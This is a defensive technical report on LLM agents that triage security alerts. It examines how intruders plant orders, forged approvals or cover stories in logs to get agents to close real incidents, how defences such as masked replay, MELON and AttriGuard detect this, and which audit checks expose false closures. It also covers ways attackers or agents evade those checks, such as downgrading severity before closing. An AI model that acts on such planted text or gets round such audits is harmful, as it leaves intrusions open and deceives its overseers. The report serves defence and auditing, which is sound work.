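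These objections apply mainly to text written for an AI, and less to cover stories, which attackers already use against people. The macOS.Gaslight program, for example, uses a name that resembles one of Apple's system services. Such a name takes the attacker no extra effort and may mislead a person or an agent. If it led an agent to close an alert, that would be an induced closure even if the attacker had never thought about AI.

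## Can an induced closure be told from an honest mistake?

An investigator can usually recognise an order, a forged approval or a forged log entry after the fact. A good cover story is harder to recognise, because a closure that relies on one leaves the same trace as an honest mistake. The investigator can tell them apart only by checking the story against a record that the intruder could not write to.

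Finding the intruder's text does not prove that it caused the closure, because agents close many real attacks without being manipulated. A closure is induced only if the agent would have left the alert open without the text. Investigators can test this by rerunning the agent with the text removed, but with the illustrative figures used below, a changed verdict means only about a 14% chance of manipulation.

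### What each type of text leaves behind

| Type of text | What the log contains | How to tell it from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Words telling a reader how to treat the alert | Read the field |
| Forged authority | An approval in a field that an outsider can write | Check which field it came from |
| Forged structure | A false end of the entry, then a verdict, all in one field | Look at the original log record |
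| Disguised text | Encoded, look-alike or invisible characters | Decode it, then treat it as one of the other types |
| Cover story | An ordinary explanation in an ordinary place | Check the claim against an independent record |

A direct order in a log about how to classify an alert is good evidence that somebody attempted manipulation, because normal use of a browser or deployment script would not produce one. That person may not be the intruder, since anyone can put text in a public server's logs by sending it a web request. To link the order to the intruder, the investigator has to find it in events that belong to the attack.

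An order in a case is much weaker evidence that the manipulation worked than that someone attempted it. In Canale's tests, such text hardly ever changed a verdict, and flash-lite closed about half of the attack alerts anyway. If flash-lite closes a case that contains an order, the most likely explanation is still that it made an honest mistake and the manipulation failed.

A forged approval may use the same words as a real one, but it appears in the wrong place. The security team records its approvals in the case system under the approver's name, whereas the sender of a web request writes its user-agent string. An investigator who knows which field a remark came from doesn't have to judge how convincing it sounds.

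This check works only if the software tracks where each piece of text came from. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving this information throughout the interface and making the model cite the fields behind any benign verdict. If the model cites a user-agent string as proof of approval, the problem is obvious. A citation is only a lead, though, because the cited fields may not be the ones that influenced the verdict. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a manipulated model can invent a justification afterwards.

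The check also fails in places where employees do write approvals, such as the reason field for emergency access. A remark there that the on-call engineer agreed would not look out of place, so the investigator has to ask the engineer whether that is true.

A similar check exposes forged structure. The logging software stored the false ending and the finished verdict in a single field, so the original record shows that both came from the sender. It is hard to know when to check, because the agent's note may omit the attack, and that omission looks much like careless work.

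Encoded text is suspicious, but on its own it is weak evidence that someone tried to manipulate the agent, because intruders also encode their programs to get them past detection tools, as in the web server example.

With a cover story, every field looks normal. Suppose the agent closes an emergency-access alert and writes that the engineer was doing routine maintenance. It may have read this in the reason field, where the intruder could have put it to deceive someone. Or it may have guessed it from the engineer's role and the time of day, which would be an honest mistake. The investigator should start by finding out where the explanation came from.

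If the agent's reason for closing the incident came from the intruder's text, the next step is to check whether it was true. A maintenance story should match a ticket that was opened before the work began and names the right machine. Without a ticket, the story was probably false, although staff sometimes skip the paperwork. Even a matching ticket doesn't prove the story true, because the intruder may have opened it.

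### Running the case again without the intruder's text

Checking a story can show that it was false, but not that it changed the verdict. Masked replay tests the effect by running the agent again on the same case without the attacker-writable text. A careful version would go like this:

1. Save everything the agent had when it decided, including the alert, the events, its search results, its instructions, and the model's version and settings.
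2. Run the agent several times on the saved case without changing anything. If the verdict already varies, a later change will mean little.
3. Replace the contents of the attacker-writable fields with neutral text.
4. Run the agent again, giving it the saved search results instead of letting it search afresh.
5. Compare the verdicts. If the agent closes the original case but leaves the masked one open, the text probably made a difference.
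6. Put the fields back one at a time to see which of them mattered.

The fourth step comes from AttriGuard, a defence that reruns an agent while it works. If the agent can act differently in the second run, small differences add up, and the two runs may end differently for reasons unrelated to the text. AttriGuard therefore holds the agent's earlier actions fixed.

In triage, this solution can miss planted text that works by misdirecting the search, such as a false address. If the text is masked but the saved results are reused, the agent would still see an empty search and would probably close the case again. An investigator who suspects this should also run a version in which the agent does its own search, although the results will vary more.

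### When masking removes the evidence

The intruder's text is often evidence too. Suppose the command on the web server contains both the encoded program and a comment that attributes it to a planned deployment. If the investigator masks the whole command, the agent no longer sees anything suspicious and may close the case again. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the comment made no difference.

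Masking can also make an honest mistake look like manipulation. Suppose there was no comment, and the agent closed the alert because the command resembled the nightly deployment. With the command masked, the agent has no reason to close the alert and may send it to an analyst. The verdict has changed because of text the intruder wrote, even though the intruder wrote it only to run a program.

A more selective mask would remove the comment and keep the program. That works when the story is separate from the evidence, but a misleading program name is part of both. Blanking a field can also skew the comparison, because an emergency-access request with no reason looks suspicious. Replacing the reason with a bland one of similar length would be fairer.

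AttriGuard rewrites outside text instead of deleting it, aiming to keep the facts and remove the pressure to act on them. One rewrite turns code-like structures into plain sentences. Another turns instructions into reports, so an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text contains that order. A third, stronger setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.

This works well against orders and forged structure. But a cover story puts little pressure on the agent, and its false claim would largely survive the rewriting as a "fact", so the agent might well close the case again. Rewriting also loses some useful information. In one test by He and colleagues, agents that worked only from rewritten text completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% when AttriGuard used the rewritten text only for checking.

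### What a changed verdict is worth

Suppose an organisation has found 1,000 false closures, of which 2% were induced, and that masked replay changes the verdict in 80% of the induced closures and 10% of the honest mistakes. The 2% and 80% are invented. The 10% is borrowed from Canale, who found that about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons other than the planted text.

| | Total | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
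|---|---|---|---|
| Induced closures | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Honest mistakes | 980 | 98 | 882 |
| All false closures | 1,000 | 114 | 886 |

Of the 114 cases in which the verdict changes, only 16 were induced, or 14%. In the form of Bayes' rule:

P(induced, given a change) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

The test is fairly good, since the verdict is eight times as likely to change after manipulation as after a mistake. But mistakes are 49 times as common in this example, so they still account for most of the changed verdicts. An unchanged verdict lowers the chance of manipulation from 2% to about 0.5%.

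The result depends heavily on which cases the investigator chooses to replay and on how often honest mistakes change:

| Share of closures induced | Honest mistakes that change | Chance of manipulation after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 62% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |

All four rows use the 80% figure for induced closures. The last row might describe cases in which the agent took its explanation from the intruder's text and that explanation proved false. Masked replay is therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for screening every false closure.

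The borrowed 10% may well be too low. Canale compared cases with and without some added text, whereas masking can remove most of the agent's evidence. Honest mistakes may also include many close calls, where a small change to the input would reverse the verdict.

Repeating the same replay may not help. Canale's main triage test gave the same verdicts when repeated, and one of the small models, scored twice on the same 83 alerts, changed only one verdict. If the agent is that consistent, ten identical replays would add little to the first. The investigator would learn more by trying several neutral wordings, because if the verdict changes with all of them, the change is less likely to be an accident of phrasing.

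### Defences that rerun an agent

Most published research on rerunning agents is about stopping attacks as they happen. Three such defences compare how an agent behaves on different versions of its input. They perform well, but they test whether outside text has hijacked an agent, which is easier than determining whether a triage verdict was manipulated.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called masked re-execution, which runs the agent a second time on the same outside text but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs make a similar tool call, such as a payment to the same person, the outside text must have prompted it, and MELON stops the agent.

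Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one piece of the input at a time and measure how much less likely the agent's action becomes. The influence of a piece of text *X* on an action *Y* is:

influence = log P(*Y*, given everything) − log P(*Y*, given everything except *X*)

In an invented example, an agent closes a case with probability 0.9, but only 0.3 if the reason field is removed. The field's influence is then log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. CausalArmor adjusts these scores for length. If a piece of outside text has more influence than the user's request, CausalArmor cleans that text and has the agent decide again. Many commercial models don't output their probabilities, so a smaller model estimates them.

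AttriGuard makes the opposite comparison to MELON. It keeps the user's request, rewrites the outside text and blocks any tool call that does not reappear in an equivalent form.

| Defence | Model protected | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | Wrongly stopped 9.3% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 3.7% | Completion fell from 73.6% to 71.0% |
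| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | Completion fell from 59.8% to 54.3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. CausalArmor was tested against an attacker that read the conversation and adapted to it, whereas the other two rows use fixed attack texts. When He and colleagues let an attacker adapt over 200 tries, it beat MELON in 82% of cases, but it beat AttriGuard in only 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 with Llama.

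Using these methods on triage verdicts raises a more basic problem. If a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, a payment that depends on the text of an email is suspicious because the user didn't ask for one. A triage agent, however, is told to close harmless alerts and leave the rest open, so both outcomes are legitimate and the choice is supposed to depend on the evidence.

He et al. exclude cases in which the user has authorised outside text to determine the action the attacker wants. In one of their examples, which is close to the boundary, a user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, and Bob otherwise. AttriGuard is meant to stop text on the page from getting the agent to email Carol. An attacker who only wants the message to go to Bob instead of Alice is exploiting a choice the user left to the page. An intruder who wants a security agent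 to close an incident instead of leaving it open is in much the same position.

The other two methods would probably also do poorly. A cover story contains no instruction, so MELON's second run would have nothing to carry out and would produce no matching call to detect. CausalArmor would compare the influence of the evidence with that of a request that favours neither verdict, and the evidence should have more influence even when the agent is right.

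A check like MELON on a case system might also detect that the agent had added a note but miss that the note was false. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed and found that 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, without needing a tool call. When MELON compares two email calls, it checks only the recipient and not the body.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying difficulty with 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplies a necessary detail, such as Alice's account number, and in another a legitimate tool supplies it. The action is the same and equally authorised in both, but in all 24 cases an influence score modelled on CausalArmor's looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool.

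The score responded to real attacks, but on average this harmless change moved it further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. At a threshold that flagged no harmless cases, the method caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

In repeated runs on the same 24 cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be chance. But when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish whole tasks, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it. The defence can therefore be useful, even though a single blocked action is poor evidence of an attack.

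The same limitation applies to masked replay. A truthful reason from an engineer and a false one from an intruder may influence the agent equally, and removing either could change the verdict. An investigator looking at a known false closure has the advantage over these defences of knowing that the alert was real. But the replay still measures only whether the text affected the verdict, not whether anyone wrote it to deceive.

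### Patterns across many closures

Induced closures may be easier to tell from honest mistakes when many false closures are examined together. Honest mistakes should be concentrated in the kinds of alert the model handles badly, whoever the intruder is. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five ways of organising the agent missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Scans of a WordPress site accounted for 20 of those 26, but only 94 of the 225. If an agent often closes a particular kind of real alert, one more such closure needs no special explanation. It is more surprising for the agent to close a kind it nearly always catches.

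How the agent investigated may also offer a clue. About a third of the wrong dismissals in that test came after searches that returned nothing. An agent would look more suspicious if it found the relevant records and then explained them away in the intruder's words. This is only a tendency, because agents also dismissed many attacks after finding records, even though nobody was misleading them.

A careful attacker could practise on the same product to learn which attacks the agent tends to close by mistake, then use one of those. The closure would then look like one of the agent's usual mistakes, and the attacker might not even need the text.

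Induced closures should also cluster around one intruder, on alerts that share an account, a machine or a piece of text, but honest mistakes cluster this way too. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, agents that had not been manipulated wrongly dismissed many alerts from a single campaign.

Treating the verdicts in such a cluster as independent can overstate the evidence of manipulation. Suppose an agent normally closes 36% of attack alerts, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's main test, and has closed all five alerts from one intruder. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of this would be 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%. But the alerts probably describe similar activity by the same account. If one misjudgment explains all five closures, the chance is closer to 36%, and the cluster is weak evidence of manipulation.

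A better comparison is within the intrusion, between alerts whose text the intruder could influence and those whose text they couldn't. Canale's adaptive attacker also targeted seven attacks in a more complete detection system. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert under attack, but each time another alert, which the attacker couldn't reach, stayed open. Such a split suggests manipulation, though it also occurs without it. In an ordinary test of the same system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, and for every attack involved, another alert stayed open. The split would be stronger evidence if it recurred across several of the intruder's attacks and the closed alerts were always the ones whose text the intruder could influence.

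The most distinctive sign of an induced closure is a series of failed attempts before it, which an honest mistake would not have. An intruder who keeps rewording a story leaves several alerts with similar activity but different explanations, followed by one that the agent closed. In Canale's adaptive test, the model called the case malicious after most attempts, and Canale suggests that defenders correlate these failures. The team would need to compare the text of both open and closed alerts, because the failed attempts and the successful one received different verdicts.

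An attacker who acts only once leaves no series of attempts and no cluster of closures, and may have chosen an alert the agent often gets wrong. This is realistic, because the successful cover stories that Canale prints all worked on the first attempt. Unless the same story turns up at another company, the investigator can only check the claim itself and run a replay, which may be inconclusive. If a genuine-looking ticket supports the claim, the accurate label for the closure is "cause unknown".

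### Reopening the case comes first

Once an analyst has good reason to think that a closed alert was real, the team has to reopen the case and contain the intrusion without waiting to learn why the agent closed it, because the intruder may still be on the server. The team should also save what the agent read, because a later change to the model or the logs could make a faithful replay impossible.

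The cause matters soon afterwards because it affects where else the team should look. After an honest mistake, the agent may have closed similar alerts involving other machines and intruders, so the team should recheck that type of alert. After an induced closure, the team should start with everything the agent closed that involves the same accounts, addresses or wording. If the cause is unclear, the team should do both.

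It can also help with attribution, or working out who was responsible. A cover story that uses the company's real ticket format and the name of an on-call engineer suggests that the writer had inside information, perhaps from an earlier theft. A stock order to ignore instructions is much weaker evidence of who wrote it, because attackers copy such text from one another.

The right repair also depends on the cause. An agent that closes alerts after empty searches needs a better way to investigate, while one that closes them because of false maintenance stories needs access to maintenance records. A team that finds a direct order in a wrongly closed case may install only a text filter, which will not prevent the next false closure if the agent would have closed the case anyway.

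## Which audit signals expose a false closure?

The most useful signals come from records that neither the agent nor the intruder wrote. If an agent closes the web server incident as a routine deployment, its note will probably sound reasonable, but the deployment system may have no record of a deployment that afternoon, and the server may still be contacting the unfamiliar address. These checks are mostly proposals, and there is little published evidence of how many false closures they catch. They also need logs that some products don't keep by default.

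### What the log has to contain

To check a closure, an investigator needs to know what changed, who changed it and what the agent had looked at. For every write to a case, the log should therefore contain:

- the field that changed, with its old and new values
- the time of the change
- the identity that made the change, and whether it belongs to a person, an agent or another program
- the agent's searches, with the period each one covered and the number of results
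- the evidence the agent cited, and the field each piece came from

Teams can easily overlook an incident's old severity rating. An incident rated informational looks like any other informational incident unless the log shows it was rated high an hour earlier.

Investigators can trust the record of an agent's searches more than the agent's list of cited evidence. The SIEM can log each search independently of the agent, but only the agent can report which evidence it relied on, and a manipulated agent may give a misleading list.

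Some designs nevertheless treat the agent's explanation as the audit trail. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models to give their reasons in three to five bullet points, which analysts can check quickly. The system graded the risk of alerts correctly 94.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether analysts could spot a wrong grade by reading the bullet points.

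### What Defender, Sentinel and ServiceNow keep

Defender's activity log is the most complete record of a single incident. According to Microsoft, it lists every change, whether a user or the system made it. Analysts open it from the incident's page, so it is better for checking one suspicious case than for searching thousands.

A company can search across incidents using the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. As of December 2025, Microsoft listed seven incident operations that this log records. They cover comments, adding and removing tags, assigning and unassigning a user, classification and status. The list has no operation for changing the severity or merging incidents. A downgrade, already the hardest of the four writes to notice, may therefore leave no trace in this log.

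Sentinel's SecurityIncident table fills much of this gap for customers who connect Sentinel to Defender. Microsoft's *Manage your SOC better with incident metrics* explains that Sentinel adds a new row whenever someone creates or updates an incident. Each row includes the severity, status, classification, closing comment, linked alerts, and the user or system that made the change. No column holds the old value, but an analyst can find it in the previous row. Several of Microsoft's sample queries keep only the newest row for each incident to avoid counting it twice, so an analyst who reused one in an audit would lose the incident's history.

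Programs that read incidents directly from Defender have to keep their own severity history. In the forum thread *Microsoft Defender Incident*, esanya2280 (2026) asked how to track severity changes with a program that checked Defender every five minutes. The only respondent said that the API has no severity history, so the program must store earlier values and compare them. The program initially filtered out low and informational incidents. That filter would hide an incident that an agent had lowered to informational, so the program needs to keep checking every incident it has already seen.

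ServiceNow's *Differences Between Audit and History Sets* describes a permanent audit table and a smaller, faster history table that holds at most 21 days of changes. If someone needs older changes, ServiceNow can rebuild the history from the audit table. But administrators can also have ServiceNow delete audit records automatically after a chosen period, and ServiceNow's *Setup your audit retention* warns that deleted records can't be restored.

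| Record | Changes it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Defender activity log | All changes to an incident | Microsoft's instructions give no period |
| Purview audit log | Seven kinds of incident change, but not severity or merges | 180 days by default |
| Sentinel SecurityIncident table | A new row for every change | Depends on the customer's settings |
| ServiceNow audit table | Field changes in audited records | Indefinitely, unless an administrator turns on deletion |
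| ServiceNow history table | A recent copy of the audit data | Up to 21 days |

Under Purview's default retention period, a company that discovers an intrusion in August will have lost the audit record of a closure in January. Microsoft says customers can extend the period to up to ten years, but the change doesn't apply to records already in the log. Longer periods also require the user who performed the activity to have a suitable licence, so a company should check whether its agent's account qualifies.

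Records of the agent's work are harder to collect. Microsoft requires an administrator to turn on audit logging for Security Copilot. The audit log then contains details such as the time and type of an activity, but the text of prompts and responses is available only through a separate Purview tool. Microsoft says Sentinel can also log searches and the use of AI tools. Those logs could give investigators a record of the agent's searches that doesn't come from the agent. Investigators would need to test whether the searches appear under the agent's name. The forum post *Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR* reports that another Microsoft agent, which searches logs on request, left no activity under its own identity.

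A log may not record everything its documentation says it does. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested Microsoft's tool for building agents and found that four documented administrative actions, including turning off an agent's conversation logging, left no audit record. Microsoft fixed all four, but in later tests two of them again produced records only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft could not reproduce the problem. Datadog, which sells a competing SIEM, didn't test changes to incidents. A team can easily copy its method for those by having an agent close, downgrade, merge and annotate test cases, then looking for the records a day later.

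Summary figures cannot replace these records. Microsoft's page for the triage agent shows its daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used. A false closure would count as completed work in all three.

### A closure that nobody could explain

A complete list of changes may not explain them. In *Observed Automation Discrepancies*, posted on Microsoft's forum in February 2026, Aar123 (2026) reported that Defender had closed a high-severity phishing incident before the SOC could review it. The activity log clearly showed the customer's own automation rules, but Aar123 found the actions of Defender's built-in automation less transparent. In a later post, Aar123 added that Defender had only partly dealt with the incident's only alert.

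Another user replied that Defender closes an incident of any severity when its automated investigation finds with confidence that it has contained the threat. The user said the closure then appears as part of the investigation, not as the result of a rule.

This unconfirmed forum report concerns Defender's built-in automation, not a language-model agent, and it doesn't mention attempted manipulation or establish that the closure was wrong. But a SOC would face the same difficulty if a triage agent logged only a time, a name and the word "resolved". Analysts would know who had closed the incident, but they would have to repeat the investigation to find out whether it should have stayed open.

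### Telling an agent from a person

An agent with its own identity is fairly easy to recognise. The logs of Entra, Microsoft's account directory, have a field called agentType. According to Microsoft, this field has different values for an agent's identity and for a user account created for an agent, while ordinary users and programs have the value "notAgentic". Programs that read the logs through Microsoft's API must explicitly request some of the newer values, including the one for an agent's user account.

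*Operational Notes* reports that the Security Alert Triage Agent still appears as "Phishing Triage Agent (Security Copilot)", so an audit rule that searches for the new name could miss its changes.

An agent that shares a person's account is much harder to identify. The setup wizard for Microsoft's triage agent accepts an existing user account in place of a new identity. An ordinary account would presumably have the value "notAgentic" whether the person or the agent was using it. Some agents use a person's account by design. Microsoft states that its triage agent for insider-risk alerts runs as the administrator who turned it on. If that account closes an alert at three in the morning, an investigator may suspect the agent but can't confirm it from the account name.

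An agent can also have its own identity and act on someone's behalf. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber investigated a test email that an agent had sent for a signed-in user. The email log recorded the user's address in the normal user field and the agent's identifier in a separate one. Graeber had to match this entry with two other logs to establish what had happened, and had to infer the type of sign-in from several fields because no single field records it. If a case system stored only the user's name, an incident closed by the agent would appear to have been closed by the user.

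In *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, Patel (2025) proposes labelling each action with a phrase such as "AI suggested, human approved" or "AI executed automatically". The label would be most reliable if the case system added it, because an agent might mislabel its own work.

### Seven signals

The table lists seven possible signs of a false closure, ordered from least to most reliant on the agent's own account. The first signs use records that the agent doesn't write.

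| Signal | Records needed | Harmless causes | How an attacker could avoid it | Reliance on the agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity continues after closure | Later logs and alerts for the same accounts, machines and addresses | Routine activity carries on | Wait, or move to another account or machine | None |
| The agent closed the case without the expected searches | The SIEM's search log and a list of searches for each type of alert | The alert already contained enough evidence | Misdirect the searches instead of preventing them | None, if the SIEM logs the searches |
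| Merged cases share no user, device or address | The contents of both cases before the merge | One campaign hit unrelated targets | Attack a machine that already has a harmless case | None |
| Severity fell shortly before closure | Every version of the case | Someone corrected the rating | Have the agent close the case without a downgrade, or downgrade it and leave it open | None |
| Case systems disagree | Status, severity and alerts from each system | Slow or partial copying | Rely on the integration to copy the false closure | Some, if one system copies the agent's changes |
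| The note cites a missing approval or ticket | The note and the ticket system | A typing error or a deleted ticket | Cite a real ticket, or none | Partial |
| The verdict rests only on attacker-writable fields | The agent's citations and a list of those fields | The alert contains little else | Get the agent to cite an irrelevant trusted field as well | Almost complete |

This order reflects how easily a manipulated agent could hide the problem, not how much each signal proves. For example, a severity history reliably shows that the agent lowered the rating, but not whether it should have. The check for missing tickets ranks lower because the agent might not cite a ticket. But if it cites one that never existed, the investigator has direct evidence that the explanation is unsupported.

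### Activity after the closure

An attack may set off more alerts after the agent has closed the case, so a team can look for later alerts on the same accounts, machines and addresses. Flagging every repeated alert would also catch harmless activity. If the company's deployment software set off the original alert, for example, it will probably do so again the next night. The check below therefore looks for kinds of alert that are new for the accounts and machines involved. The numbers are illustrative.

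```
for each case closed as a false positive in the last 14 days:
    entities = accounts, machines and addresses in the case
    remove entities that appear in more than 20 other cases
    known = kinds of alert in the closed case,
            plus kinds these entities set off in the previous 30 days
    for each later alert, open or closed, that involves these entities:
        if the kind of alert is not in known:
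            send the old case and the new alert to an analyst
```

If the intruder on the web server starts copying a database the day after the closure, this check would connect the resulting alert to the old case, even if Defender put it in a new incident. Excluding the most common entities prevents a shared network address from linking hundreds of unrelated cases, but it could also exclude a busy web server that the intruder was using.

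The search has to include closed alerts, because the agent may have accepted the same cover story again. It would still miss an intruder who waited two weeks or repeated only familiar actions. Finding no further alerts would not show that the closure was correct, since the detection software in Canale's simulation missed nearly half of the attacks. A team could check more thoroughly by searching the raw logs for specific traces, such as another connection to the unfamiliar address. That takes more computing and someone has to choose the traces, so the team might reserve it for closures of its most serious alerts.

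### Missing and empty searches

For each type of alert, a team can list the searches a competent analyst would run before closing it. After an encoded command, for example, the agent should find out which account and program started it, whether the deployment system has a matching job, and what the server did next. The audit compares this list with the SIEM's search log. It should also check that each search covered the right time range and machine.

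A related check would flag every closure that followed only empty searches. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test an audit, but their results allow a rough estimate of how well this check would work. Across their five approaches, it would have flagged 1,148 closures, of which 211 (about 18%) had wrongly dismissed a real attack alert. Those 211 were about a third of all the wrong closures.

This is only a modest improvement on checking closures at random. The five approaches made about 600 wrong closures and at most 5,110 correct ones, so at least a tenth of all closures were wrong. Checking only the flagged closures would have found less than twice as many attack alerts as checking the same number of random ones. The yield would probably be far lower in a real queue, where attacks are likely to account for a much smaller share of alerts than the 18% in the test. If that share were 1% and the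 agents behaved in the same way, only about 1% of the flagged closures would be attack alerts.

These figures describe mistakes that agents running GPT-4.1 made without being manipulated, and a search that returns nothing is different from one that was never run. An attacker might also cause empty searches by planting a false address, and the check could then catch the resulting false closure too. But if the false address belonged to a real, harmless machine, the search would return plenty of ordinary records.

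When a search is missing, running it may be more useful than sending the closure to an analyst. In Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA agent, the deciding model can likewise request another round of investigation if evidence is missing.

### A downgrade before the closure

A team may forbid its agent to close high-severity cases, or have analysts recheck those closures. An agent could get round either rule by lowering the severity first. Sentinel's table contains enough information to detect this:

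```
for each incident in SecurityIncident:
    rows = all rows for the incident, oldest first
    last_downgrade = none
    for each row after the first:
        previous = the row before it
        if row.Severity is lower than previous.Severity:
            last_downgrade = row
        if row.Status is "Closed" and previous.Status is not "Closed":
            if last_downgrade exists and is at most 24 hours older than row:
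                report the old and new severity,
                and ModifiedBy for the downgrade and the closure
```

The check also works if the agent changes the severity and status in one request, because the same row counts as both the downgrade and the closure.

Most of the flags would probably be harmless. An analyst who decides an alert is a false positive may lower its severity before closing it, and Defender can recalculate the severity when it connects new alerts to the incident. The ModifiedBy column should help separate these causes. Microsoft doesn't list severity among the fields its triage agent changes, so a downgrade under that agent's identity would be worth investigating even if no closure follows.

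An agent that waited 25 hours would escape a 24-hour limit, and a longer limit would produce more false alarms. The check also misses incidents that the agent downgrades but never closes. The team could find those with a separate query that lists every open incident an agent has lowered to informational. The query should return few incidents if the team doesn't normally let agents change the severity.

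### Merges between unrelated cases

This check compares the users, devices and addresses in both cases and flags a merge if they have none in common. It has to use the cases as they were before the merge, since some systems delete the originals. In Sentinel, earlier rows should still show which alerts belonged to which incident, which would also help an analyst separate the merged incidents.

The history can also show whether Defender or someone else performed the merge. Documentation from VOSS, whose software can read Defender incidents, includes a sample record of a merged incident. The last change came about 12 seconds after the incident was created, and its source is listed as Defender's alert correlation. If a triage agent performed the merge, that field should contain the agent's identity instead.

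False alarms are likely when several people receive the same fraudulent email, because an analyst may reasonably combine their cases even though the cases share no user or device. Comparing file names and email senders as well would remove some of these false alarms.

The more serious weakness is that harmful merges may look justified. In the earlier example, the attack and the deployment alerts involved the same web server, so this check would not flag the merge. A stricter version could require the cases to share something more specific than a busy server, such as an unusual program or account. Attackers could still look for a machine where harmless alerts are common and imitate the activity that causes them.

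### Case systems that disagree

If a company tracks the same case in Defender and ServiceNow, a program can regularly compare the status, severity and number of open alerts in each. A closed ServiceNow ticket with four active alerts in Defender deserves attention. A ticket that an analyst has reopened also deserves attention if the Defender incident is still resolved, because the correction may have reached only one system.

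The program should allow time for copying, or it will report every closure too recent to have been copied. Some permanent differences are also harmless. For example, the two systems may use different severity scales, and a merge in Defender can leave two tickets for one incident.

This comparison is mainly useful for finding incomplete closures and unfinished corrections. It won't catch a false closure that the integration copied correctly, because the second record only repeats the agent's decision.

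### Approvals that do not exist

A similar check exists in work on money laundering, where analysts also have to decide which alerts to investigate. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the model gives a verdict, a short explanation and the IDs of the evidence for each important claim. A separate verifier then checks that every cited ID exists in the material the model received, and that amounts, dates and the order of events match that evidence.

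A security team could treat the agent's closing note in the same way. If the note cites a maintenance ticket, the check would look it up and confirm four things:

1. The ticket exists.
2. Someone opened it before the suspicious activity began.
3. It names the same machine and the same kind of work.
4. The person who approved it isn't using the account under investigation.

Checking outside the alert matters. The models in Canale's main test cited only real events, so a verifier that looked for invented ones would have missed all of their false closures. It would also pass a false reason for emergency access, because the log entry exists even though its contents are untrue.

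Some missing tickets will be harmless. The agent may have copied a number incorrectly, or staff may have moved the ticket to another system. A failed lookup should therefore be checked with the engineer or the supposed approver, using contact details that didn't come from the alert.

An attacker can avoid the ticket lookup by giving a vague explanation without a ticket number. The team could require a ticket for any closure that relies on planned work. Checking who approved the work would catch some tickets that an intruder opened from a stolen account, but probably not the misuse of a genuine ticket for the right server.

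A language model can also invent a ticket number when no one has manipulated it, so the check shows only that a closure lacks support. Masked replay can help investigate the cause.

### Verdicts based on the intruder's text

For this check, the team marks every field an outsider can write and removes it from the agent's list of evidence. If nothing remains, the closure goes to an analyst. Suppose the agent closed the web server incident because a comment in the command mentioned a planned deployment. With the command removed, the agent would have no evidence for its verdict. A matching job in the deployment system would be independent support if the intruder couldn't create one.

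The list of fields needs regular review because a field may be trustworthy in one case and not in another. For example, an account name normally comes from the company's directory, but anyone can type an invented one in a failed login attempt.

Many correct closures would also fail the test, because the command line is often the main evidence and a small company may have no deployment records to confirm it.

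The check also depends on the agent citing its real reasons, which it may not do. An agent that closed the case because of the intruder's comment might also cite the time of day and the server's name, which the intruder didn't write. The closure would then pass the check, although neither fact shows that the command was harmless.

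## Does human review catch false closures?

Human review catches some false closures, but far fewer when reviewers can see the agent's verdict. In a randomised trial at Microsoft, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails it had falsely labelled "not malicious", while analysts who worked without the agent missed 17%. Even if a team hides the verdict, rechecking a random 5% of closures gives it only about a 4% chance of catching any particular false one, because most closures never reach a reviewer.

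### Microsoft's trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's phishing agent shortly before its general release. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Each sorted 25 reported emails into "malicious" and "not malicious", using the text of the email, screenshots of where its links led, and cleaned copies of its attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

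| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Its verdict and written reason |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the Aware group | Nothing |

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for the analysts to catch. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a phishing email and attached the agent's explanation of a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email posing as a Microsoft 365 message came with the agent's explanation of a genuine one. Every queue contained one such email, one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, and 23 emails that the agent had judged correctly.

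The table gives the share of wrong answers. Bono doesn't report these figures for the Blind group.

| Email | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Phishing, agent wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
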